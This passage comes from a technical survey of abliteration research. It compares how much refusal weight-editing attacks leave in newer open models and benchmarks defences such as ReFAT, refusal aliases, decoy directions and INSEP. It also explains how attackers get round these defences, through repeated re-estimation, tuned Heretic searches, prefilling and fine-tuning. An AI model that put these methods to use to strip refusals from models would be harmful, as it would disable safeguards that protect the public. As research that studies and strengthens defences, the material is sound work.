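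The adjustment for the main Qwen pair also depends on the prompts, because the gap between the unedited models was 43.2 points on code requests but only 5.3 on public prompts. On public prompts alone, directional edits left 11.0 points more refusal in the newer model, or 5.7 points more after the adjustment. In the OLMo pair, directional edits left more refusal in the newer model on both public prompts (45.2 points) and code requests (4.8 points).

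Neither source is clearly better. The public test sets appeared before any of the ten models, so developers could have trained their models to refuse those prompts. The code collection dates from May 2026, after every model except Qwen3.8-27B had come out. But many edited models refused none of its requests, which makes them hard to tell apart.

### One search for each result

Each figure for the four main pairs comes from a single search. If repeated searches vary as much on these models as on the small pair, a difference between two releases has to exceed about 26 points to be distinguishable from noise. Five of the 16 differences in the main pairs exceed that. They are the increases for difference-in-means ablation and ARA in Qwen, the increases for difference-in-means ablation and MPOA in OLMo, and the decrease for ARA in Gemma.

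The noise may also depend on how much refusal remains, since a refusal rate near 50% can move far in either direction but one near 2% cannot fall far. Young tested this by assuming that searches vary by a constant amount in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The standard deviation is then about 21 points at a refusal rate of 50%, but only about 3 points at 4%. Under this assumption, only MPOA's increase in the OLMo pair stands out from the noise. The repeated searches fit both assumptions about equally well.

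The OLMo increase is also less certain than the agreement between three directional methods suggests. Every search used the same seed, and difference-in-means ablation and MPOA have the same range of settings, so their searches started with the same 30 random settings. A poor starting set could have hurt both methods on Olmo-3.1-32B.

Averaged over the four main pairs, directional edits left 12.8 points more refusal on the newer model, but the 95% interval runs from −13.9 to +39.5, which includes no change. Young estimates that real differences account for between 20% and 80% of the variation between pairs, depending on the scale and the assumption about noise. The results rule out a large increase for every method in every pair, but they don't reliably rank the four families.

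Young lists a companion benchmark, *The Selection Rule Can Reverse LLM Abliteration Tool Comparisons*, as in preparation. It compares two versions of Heretic with other tools and published edits, mainly on Qwen2.5 models. It shares 19 models and their stored answers with the release study, so it won't be an independent check.

### Published edits that remove more

Residual refusal in Young's study is what remained after 100 trials under a strict divergence limit, and some edits published by other people removed more. Young tested eight published edits, covering five of his ten original models, and four left less refusal than his own best edit of the same model. Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts after a published edit, compared with 14.0% after his best edit. For Olmo-3.1-32B, the figures were 0.7% and 10.8%. The published edits had a higher teacher-forced divergence, 0.085 to 0.151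 compared with 0.042 to 0.060, but their average capability scores stayed within a point of the original models' scores.

Olmo-3.1-32B refused 65.0% of the prompts after Young's MPOA edit, so the same model can seem to resist abliteration strongly or hardly at all, depending on the edit. If one edit lowers refusal, then refusal can fall at least that far, even if other searches did not find a way to lower it.

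These figures come from a test in which Young turned reasoning off, although Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-4B reason before answering by default. A model's refusal can depend partly on its reasoning, so these two models might refuse more in ordinary use than in the test.

### Why Olmo 3.1 resisted directional edits

In Young's tests, MPOA removed more refusal than SOM ablation on the older OLMo model but less on the newer one. A change in post-training is one possible cause. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal Geometry Reflects Refusal Training*, found that training a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to begin its refusals in more varied ways could spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken single-direction ablation. Young's results on larger OLMo models fit this, because SOM ablation removes several directions, which may have helped on the newer model. Young did not measure how many dimensions refusal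 occupies in either model. The OLMo developers publish their training data, so researchers could at least check whether the refusals in it became more varied.

Experiments on smaller models show that training data can change how well an edit works even when the architecture stays the same. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) compared seven versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on different safety data. They ablated refusal at inference time and tested each version on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. According to Young, the version with the full set of safety measures was the most robust, and those trained only to refuse were the most fragile. With 50 harmful prompts, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only large differences between versions are reliable.

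In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied the same kind of directional edit to 24 models, from 0.6 billion to 1 trillion parameters. How much refusal the edit removed did not depend on model size. The best predictors were the type of safety training and the architecture, but developers choose both, and the models came from only ten developers, so the effects of training and architecture are hard to separate.

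The survey also tests only one standard edit, so a weak result doesn't prove that a model is hard to edit. Hadetskyi and colleagues found that spreading the edit evenly over a model's depth could reduce refusal by up to 70 points more than choosing the layers with the strongest refusal signal. Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7, which they class as fully resistant, might therefore refuse less after an edit tuned for them.

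Architecture is a less likely explanation in the OLMo pair. Both models have about 32 billion parameters and 64 layers, and both rescale each layer's output. Correcting MPOA for that rescaling still left a gap of 57.0 points between them. The newer model uses sliding-window attention in 48 layers, which lets each token draw on only the most recent 4,096 tokens. But nearly every test prompt combined with its answer was shorter than that, and in those cases the window would have left nothing out.

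The architectural change in the main Qwen pair is larger. Some of Qwen3.8-27B's layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent form that carries a running summary of the text, and this summary might hold refusal information that a residual-stream direction misses. But MPOA reduced the model's refusal to 14.0%, so directional edits can still work on the new design. The design is also unlikely to explain ARA's weaker result, since ARA edits the same matrices as MPOA.

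Later layers might also compensate for the edit by writing part of the refusal signal back. If Olmo-3.1-32B does this more than its predecessor, it would keep more of its refusal behavior after the same edit. ARA's success on the model is only weak evidence against this explanation, because ARA may have suppressed the compensation in the layers it edited.

Young did not measure compensation, but researchers could do so by recording how much each layer writes along the refusal direction before and after an edit. Suppose an edit reduces layer 30's contribution on harmful prompts from 4 to 0, and the contribution of layer 45, which was not edited, rises from 1 to 3.5. Layer 45 would then have restored most of the signal the edit removed. If the model still refused but no later layer's contribution had increased, the cause would have to be something else, such as another direction or a part of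 the original signal that the edit missed.

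## Defences tested against the refined edits

Olmo-3.1-32B may resist directional edits by accident of its training, but several research teams have tried to build in such resistance deliberately. They train refusals that survive ablation or that run through a longer answer, disguise the direction an attacker estimates, or make harmful and harmless prompts hard to tell apart along that direction. These defences must be in place before a model's first release, because an attacker who has the original weights can edit those instead.

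### Training refusal to survive ablation

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes ReFAT, which fine-tunes a model to refuse harmful requests while its refusal direction is ablated. During training, the method estimates the difference-in-means direction from random samples of prompts and ablates it from the activations of the harmful ones, so the model has to rely on other signals of harm to refuse. The ablation sets the component along the direction to its average on harmless prompts, as the affine edit does, because setting it to zero degraded the model in early tests.

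ReFAT was designed mainly to stop jailbreak prompts. Yu and colleagues studied four kinds of jailbreak on three models and found that successful ones push activations away from the refusal direction. When they reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful prompts, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. Adversarial training can therefore ablate the direction instead of searching for jailbreaks, which takes less computation and also trains the model to withstand abliteration. Young reports that ReFAT cut the success rate of ablation on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%.

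DeepRefusal, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2025, ablates the refusal direction at random during fine-tuning so that the model learns to rebuild its refusal. According to Young, this cut attack success by about 95%.

Extended refusal, from Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025), trains the model to give longer refusals. An ordinary refusal is short and formulaic, so an edit only has to disrupt its first few words, whereas a longer one spreads the signal over more tokens. Young reports that abliteration reduced refusal by at most 10% in models trained this way, compared with 70–80% in the original models. However, Brugere and colleagues note that the developers tested only plain ablation, on three models, and did not compare extended refusal with any other defence. An attacker who measured the refusal direction inside the longer answers, instead of at the end of the prompt, might find the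 signal again.

A defence that withstands plain ablation can still fail against a tuned edit. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested ReFAT on Llama-3-8B as a comparison for their own defence. Plain ablation succeeded on only 4.4% of harmful prompts, but Heretic succeeded on 85.3%, close to the 88.7% on the undefended model. The ReFAT model also answered only 60.4% of a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, down from 94.8%.

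### Disguising the direction

Other defences leave the model's way of refusing alone and try to make the attacker ablate the wrong thing. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, replaces the refusal direction with a random vector, the alias. In the simplest case, with r for the refusal direction and a for the alias, each matrix W that writes to the residual stream becomes

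W' = (I − rrᵀ)W + arᵀW

The first term is plain abliteration, and the second writes the removed signal back along the alias. In the earlier example with r = (0.6, 0.8), ablation removed a component of 2 from (2, 1), leaving (0.8, −0.6). If the alias is also (0.8, −0.6), the second term adds 2 times the alias, and the matrix now writes (2.4, −1.8), which has no component along r. The method, called AMRA, then adjusts the matrices that read from the stream so that they respond to the aliases as they used to respond to the refusal direction.

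The defended model still contains the signal, so an attacker who measures that model can find an alias. The protection probably comes from giving different matrices different aliases, since a direction measured at one layer would then miss most of the other aliases. An attack that removes each layer's own direction might work better, but Truong tested only one standard attack.

The results were mixed. On a score where higher values mean more refusal, undefended Llama-3-8B fell from 10.0 to 5.7 after abliteration, and the defended version fell to 7.8. Gemma-2-9B fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and to −1.3 with it, so the attack still partly worked. The defence also made Gemma much worse at maths, lowering its GSM8K score from 56.2% to 33.6%. Truong also reports low rates of harmful output, but these appear to have been measured before the attack, since the undefended models have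 rates of only 2%.

Muhamed's team adds a false signal instead of moving the real one. Their method, decoy direction optimisation (DDO), takes over neurons in the MLP blocks that normally write very little. Each one reads the activation's component a along the refusal direction and writes along a decoy direction at right angles to it, with a size proportional to

βa²σ(βa)

where β is a setting and σ is the same function as in the loss for direct preference optimisation. With β = 1, a component of 3 gives 8.6 and a component of −3 gives 0.4, so the decoy appears mainly on harmful prompts. Random decoys gave little protection: ablation still succeeded on 72.3% of prompts, compared with 85.1% on undefended Llama-3-8B. After Muhamed and colleagues trained the decoys against a simulated attack, it succeeded on 1.8%.

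An example with two coordinates, one for refusal and one for the decoy, shows how a decoy can protect refusal. Suppose that on harmful prompts an early layer writes 10 to the decoy coordinate and a later layer writes 2 to the refusal coordinate. The attacker measures differences of (0, 10) after the early layer and (2, 10) after the later one, and normalizes them to the unit directions (0, 1) and (0.196, 0.981). During the attack, the early ablation removes the decoy. The later layer then writes (2, 0), and ablating (0.196, 0.981) leaves (1.92, −0.38), which removes only 4% of the refusal signal.

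The order of the layers matters because the ablation would remove both the decoy and the refusal signal if they reached it together, as (2, 10). Muhamed and colleagues likewise found that in some models the decoys have to come before the layers that cause refusal. The example also suggests that an attacker can defeat the defence by measuring again with the first ablation in place, since the difference that remains, (1.92, −0.38), is nearly pure refusal.

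The team also tested this attack, re-estimating the directions up to eight times while keeping all earlier ablations active. The table gives the results on Llama-3-8B in per cent. Representation Rerouting is the defence that SOM ablation partly overcame on Mistral. Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model against disturbances to its activations, and RepBend reshapes a model's representations during training.

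| Defence | Plain ablation | Heretic, 200 trials | Repeated re-estimation, worst case | Harmless lookalike prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | not given | 94.8 |
| Representation Rerouting | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 | 95.6 |
| LAT | 6.8 | 82.3 | not given | 20.8 |
| ReFAT | 4.4 | 85.3 | 60 | 60.4 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 | 98.4 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 | 91.6 |

Every defence in the table stops plain ablation, but none holds up well against repeated re-estimation. The 65% decoy result is for a version with eight groups of decoys, while the other decoy figures are for a version with one decoy neuron per layer. In a version without separate groups, removing several directions at once raised the attack's success rate from 4% with one direction to 39% with sixteen.

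Decoys kept the success rate of plain ablation below 10% on all six model families in the main comparison. The trained defences were less consistent. Plain ablation had a success rate of 81.0% against RepBend on Mistral-7B and 77.6% against Representation Rerouting on Qwen3-8B. The team ran Heretic and the repeated attack only on Llama-3-8B, so it is unclear how well the decoys would resist them on other models.

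Muhamed and colleagues report that one run of their decoy defence takes about two minutes on a single graphics processor, 30 to 450 times less compute than one run of the trained defences. In the main comparison, however, they tried 30 settings per model, which takes about an hour, as long as one run of Representation Rerouting. The trained defences needed three to five runs per model, so the decoys still used less compute, but by a smaller factor.

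### Making the two sets of prompts overlap

INSEP aims to leave the attacker with no useful difference in means to find. Brugere and colleagues take the components of harmful and harmless activations along the difference-in-means direction and define their separability as

d = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

where m is the mean of each set of components and v is its variance. Suppose two harmful prompts have components of 4 and 6 and two harmless ones have 0 and 2. The means are 5 and 1 and both variances are 1, so d = 16/2 = 8. If training changes the components to 1 and 5 for the harmful prompts and 0 and 4 for the harmless ones, the means are 3 and 2, the variances are 4, and d falls to 1/8. Doubling all the components would leave d unchanged, so the model can't reduce it just by shrinking its activations.

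Each training step draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, selects the 64 of each that are easiest to separate, and reduces d at the layer where it is highest. Reducing d alone could destroy the model's ability to refuse, so other terms in the objective reward the model for repeating the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless prompts. Another term trains it to refuse even when its reply already begins with something like "Sure, here is".

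In Llama-3.2-1B, INSEP reduced the chance that a random harmful prompt had a larger component along the estimated direction than a random harmless one from 99.7% to 48.8%, about what random guessing would give. A linear classifier that could use any direction still ranked the prompts correctly 99.9% of the time. The model therefore keeps information that it could use to refuse, and INSEP prevents only the difference-in-means method from detecting it.

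An attacker might instead ablate the classifier's direction. This raised harm to 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the undefended model, but harm was 0.036 in the defended model. In the original model, the same direction separates the prompts from the first layer onward, so Brugere and colleagues conclude that it tracks what a prompt is about rather than whether the model will refuse.

### Scoring a defence without rewarding a broken model

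The team compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The six were ReFAT, AMRA, LAT, Representation Rerouting, ART and Booster. ART also trains models to keep refusing after ablation, and Booster defends against harmful fine-tuning. Four of the five attacks edit the weights: difference-in-means ablation, the affine edit, SOM ablation and Heretic. The fifth, prefilling, writes an agreeable opening for the model's reply and lets the model continue.

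A classifier scored the harm in the attacked models' answers to held-out questions. To avoid rewarding defences that damage the model, the researchers combined harm with several measures of usefulness:

composite = (1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU defended / MMLU undefended)

Coherence is the share of answers that are well-formed text, and directness is the share that address the question. The overall score is the lowest of the three behavioural measures, so a model that refuses everything scores low even if its refusals are well written.

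On Qwen2.5-7B, for example, AMRA had an average harm of 0.063, slightly lower than INSEP's 0.075. But only 52.7% of AMRA's answers were direct, and it kept about 85% of the original MMLU score, so its composite is 0.937 × 0.527 × 0.848 ≈ 0.42. INSEP kept its full MMLU score, and its worst behaviour was a 6.4% over-refusal rate, so its composite is 0.925 × 0.936 ≈ 0.87. A ranking by harm alone would put AMRA first. LAT is a more extreme case on Llama-3.2-1B, where its harm was 0.003 because it refused about 87% of harmless prompts.

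The table gives averages over the eight models. The last column replaces average harm with harm under the most damaging attack.

| Defence | Average harm | Composite | Composite, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.083 | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Representation Rerouting | 0.308 | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.352 | 0.556 | 0.403 |
| LAT | 0.225 | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.377 | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.499 | 0.469 | 0.170 |
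| ReFAT | 0.586 | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA (seven models) | 0.162 | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP's lead is largest in the last column, which applies to an attacker who tries every method. INSEP did worst on Mistral-7B, with a composite of 0.629. Its strongest single result was against Heretic, which reached an average harm of 0.820 on the undefended models and 0.081 on the models with INSEP.

### How far to trust the benchmark

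The team that designed INSEP also designed the benchmark and the composite score. They chose INSEP's training prompts by testing candidates against a set of attacks on Llama-3.2-1B, while the other defences mostly ran at their published settings. They reimplemented ReFAT, ART and AMRA from the papers because no code was public, and tested ART alone although its developers proposed it as an addition to other defences. Some of the low scores may therefore reflect the implementation.

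ReFAT did worse than no defence in this benchmark, but the published version resisted plain ablation well when Muhamed and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B. Both teams found partial protection on Mistral-7B, from the only model family that both studies tested at 7 billion parameters.

Brugere and colleagues checked some of these advantages. INSEP trains against prefilling, one of the five attacks, but it still has the highest average, 0.789, when that attack is excluded. They also gave INSEP and four competitors 100 trials each to find better settings for Qwen2.5-7B. AMRA's composite rose from 0.42 to 0.74, so its default settings were poor. The best competitor, Representation Rerouting, reached 0.763, which is below the 0.864 that INSEP scored with its default settings.

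The attacks estimated their directions from prompts that largely overlapped INSEP's training data, so the defence might hide the difference between the two classes only for those prompts. To test this on Llama-3.2-1B, the team repeated difference-in-means ablation with prompts from a separate collection. The estimated direction separated the two classes somewhat better (65% instead of 48.8%), but harm was only 0.033, compared with 0.489 on the undefended model. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one attack on one small model.

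INSEP normally trains at the last token of the prompt. When the attacker could choose to measure at any of the last five tokens, worst-case harm on Llama-3.2-1B rose to 0.328. Training INSEP at all five positions reduced worst-case harm to 0.133 but took more than three times as many steps.

Some of the attacks were also weak. SOM ablation reached a harm score of only 0.197 on undefended Qwen2.5-7B, although its developers reported much higher attack success. The prompts and scoring differed, but Brugere and colleagues also describe searching only over layers, whereas the SOM team searched over combinations of directions. SOM ablation was still the most damaging attack on INSEP in four of the eight models, and a full search might do more damage.

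The most important missing test is against an attack that optimises its direction for its effect on the defended model. The benchmark's attackers measured the defended model, but all of them, even Heretic, started from differences between activations. Wollschläger and colleagues' gradient method and WRDO's learned weights choose directions by what the model does after the edit, so hiding the difference in means might not stop them. Young warns that defences built around direction estimation may also be less useful against methods that don't rely on it, such as ARA.

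The benchmark also leaves out some strong competitors, including DeepRefusal, extended refusal and RepBend, which resisted Heretic best in the other team's tests. The decoy method came out after the evaluation, so neither study compares it with INSEP.

An attacker can also switch to ordinary fine-tuning. After 100 steps of training on harmful data, Llama-3.2-1B with INSEP had a harm score of 0.717, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727. None of the other defences changed the score by more than 0.07. Defences against fine-tuning can also fail against abliteration. In a study Young cites, the best of 96 single-layer abliterations still succeeded 79–98% of the time against such defences, compared with 99% on the undefended model.

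### Controls outside the weights

A company that runs a model for its customers can filter requests, monitor use and withdraw access. These controls don't depend on where refusal is located in the model, so they can work even on a model that no longer refuses. They also cover some attacks that defences built into the weights miss. PAIR, which uses one language model to rewrite harmful requests for another, succeeded on 36.3% of prompts against the best version of the decoy defence. Muhamed and colleagues recommend input classifiers for such attacks.

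Hosts can also distinguish between customers, which a model's weights can't do reliably. Security researchers may need a model that will analyse an attack, and a defence that made abliteration impossible would also have blocked the Swiss courts' edit. A host could offer such users a modified model after checking who they are and what they need it for. This is the best argument for giving defenders access through a hosted service, since the host can still see and stop misuse.

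Customer checks alone aren't enough, because a customer can lie, lose control of an account or change their plans. A classifier can apply limits to every customer, such as blocking help with biological weapons while allowing a court to translate a description of an assault. Muhamed and colleagues cite a study in which novices with a language model's help were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks with possible harmful uses as those with only the internet. About 90% of the participants said they had little difficulty getting such information despite the models' safeguards. This supports adding a separate filter for the most dangerous subjects, even around models whose refusals haven't been removed.

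A classifier strict enough to catch disguised requests will also block some legitimate ones. Security work is especially hard to judge because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A host that checks its customers could relax the malware filter for a known security team without relaxing it for everyone, but the checks take time and money, and they require users to disclose work they may have good reason to keep confidential.

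Sites that distribute model files have fewer options. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology assigns them some responsibility for monitoring and reducing misuse, and Muhamed and colleagues suggest that they could add decoys to models before distributing them. Decoys only protect refusals that a model still has, so they wouldn't help with an upload that no longer refuses. A site could remove such uploads or restrict who can download them, but it can't recall existing copies. An audit that the team cites found more than 8,600 models with altered safety behaviour and tens of millions of downloads. More than half of the models were in a format meant for people's own computers, where hosts can't control their use.
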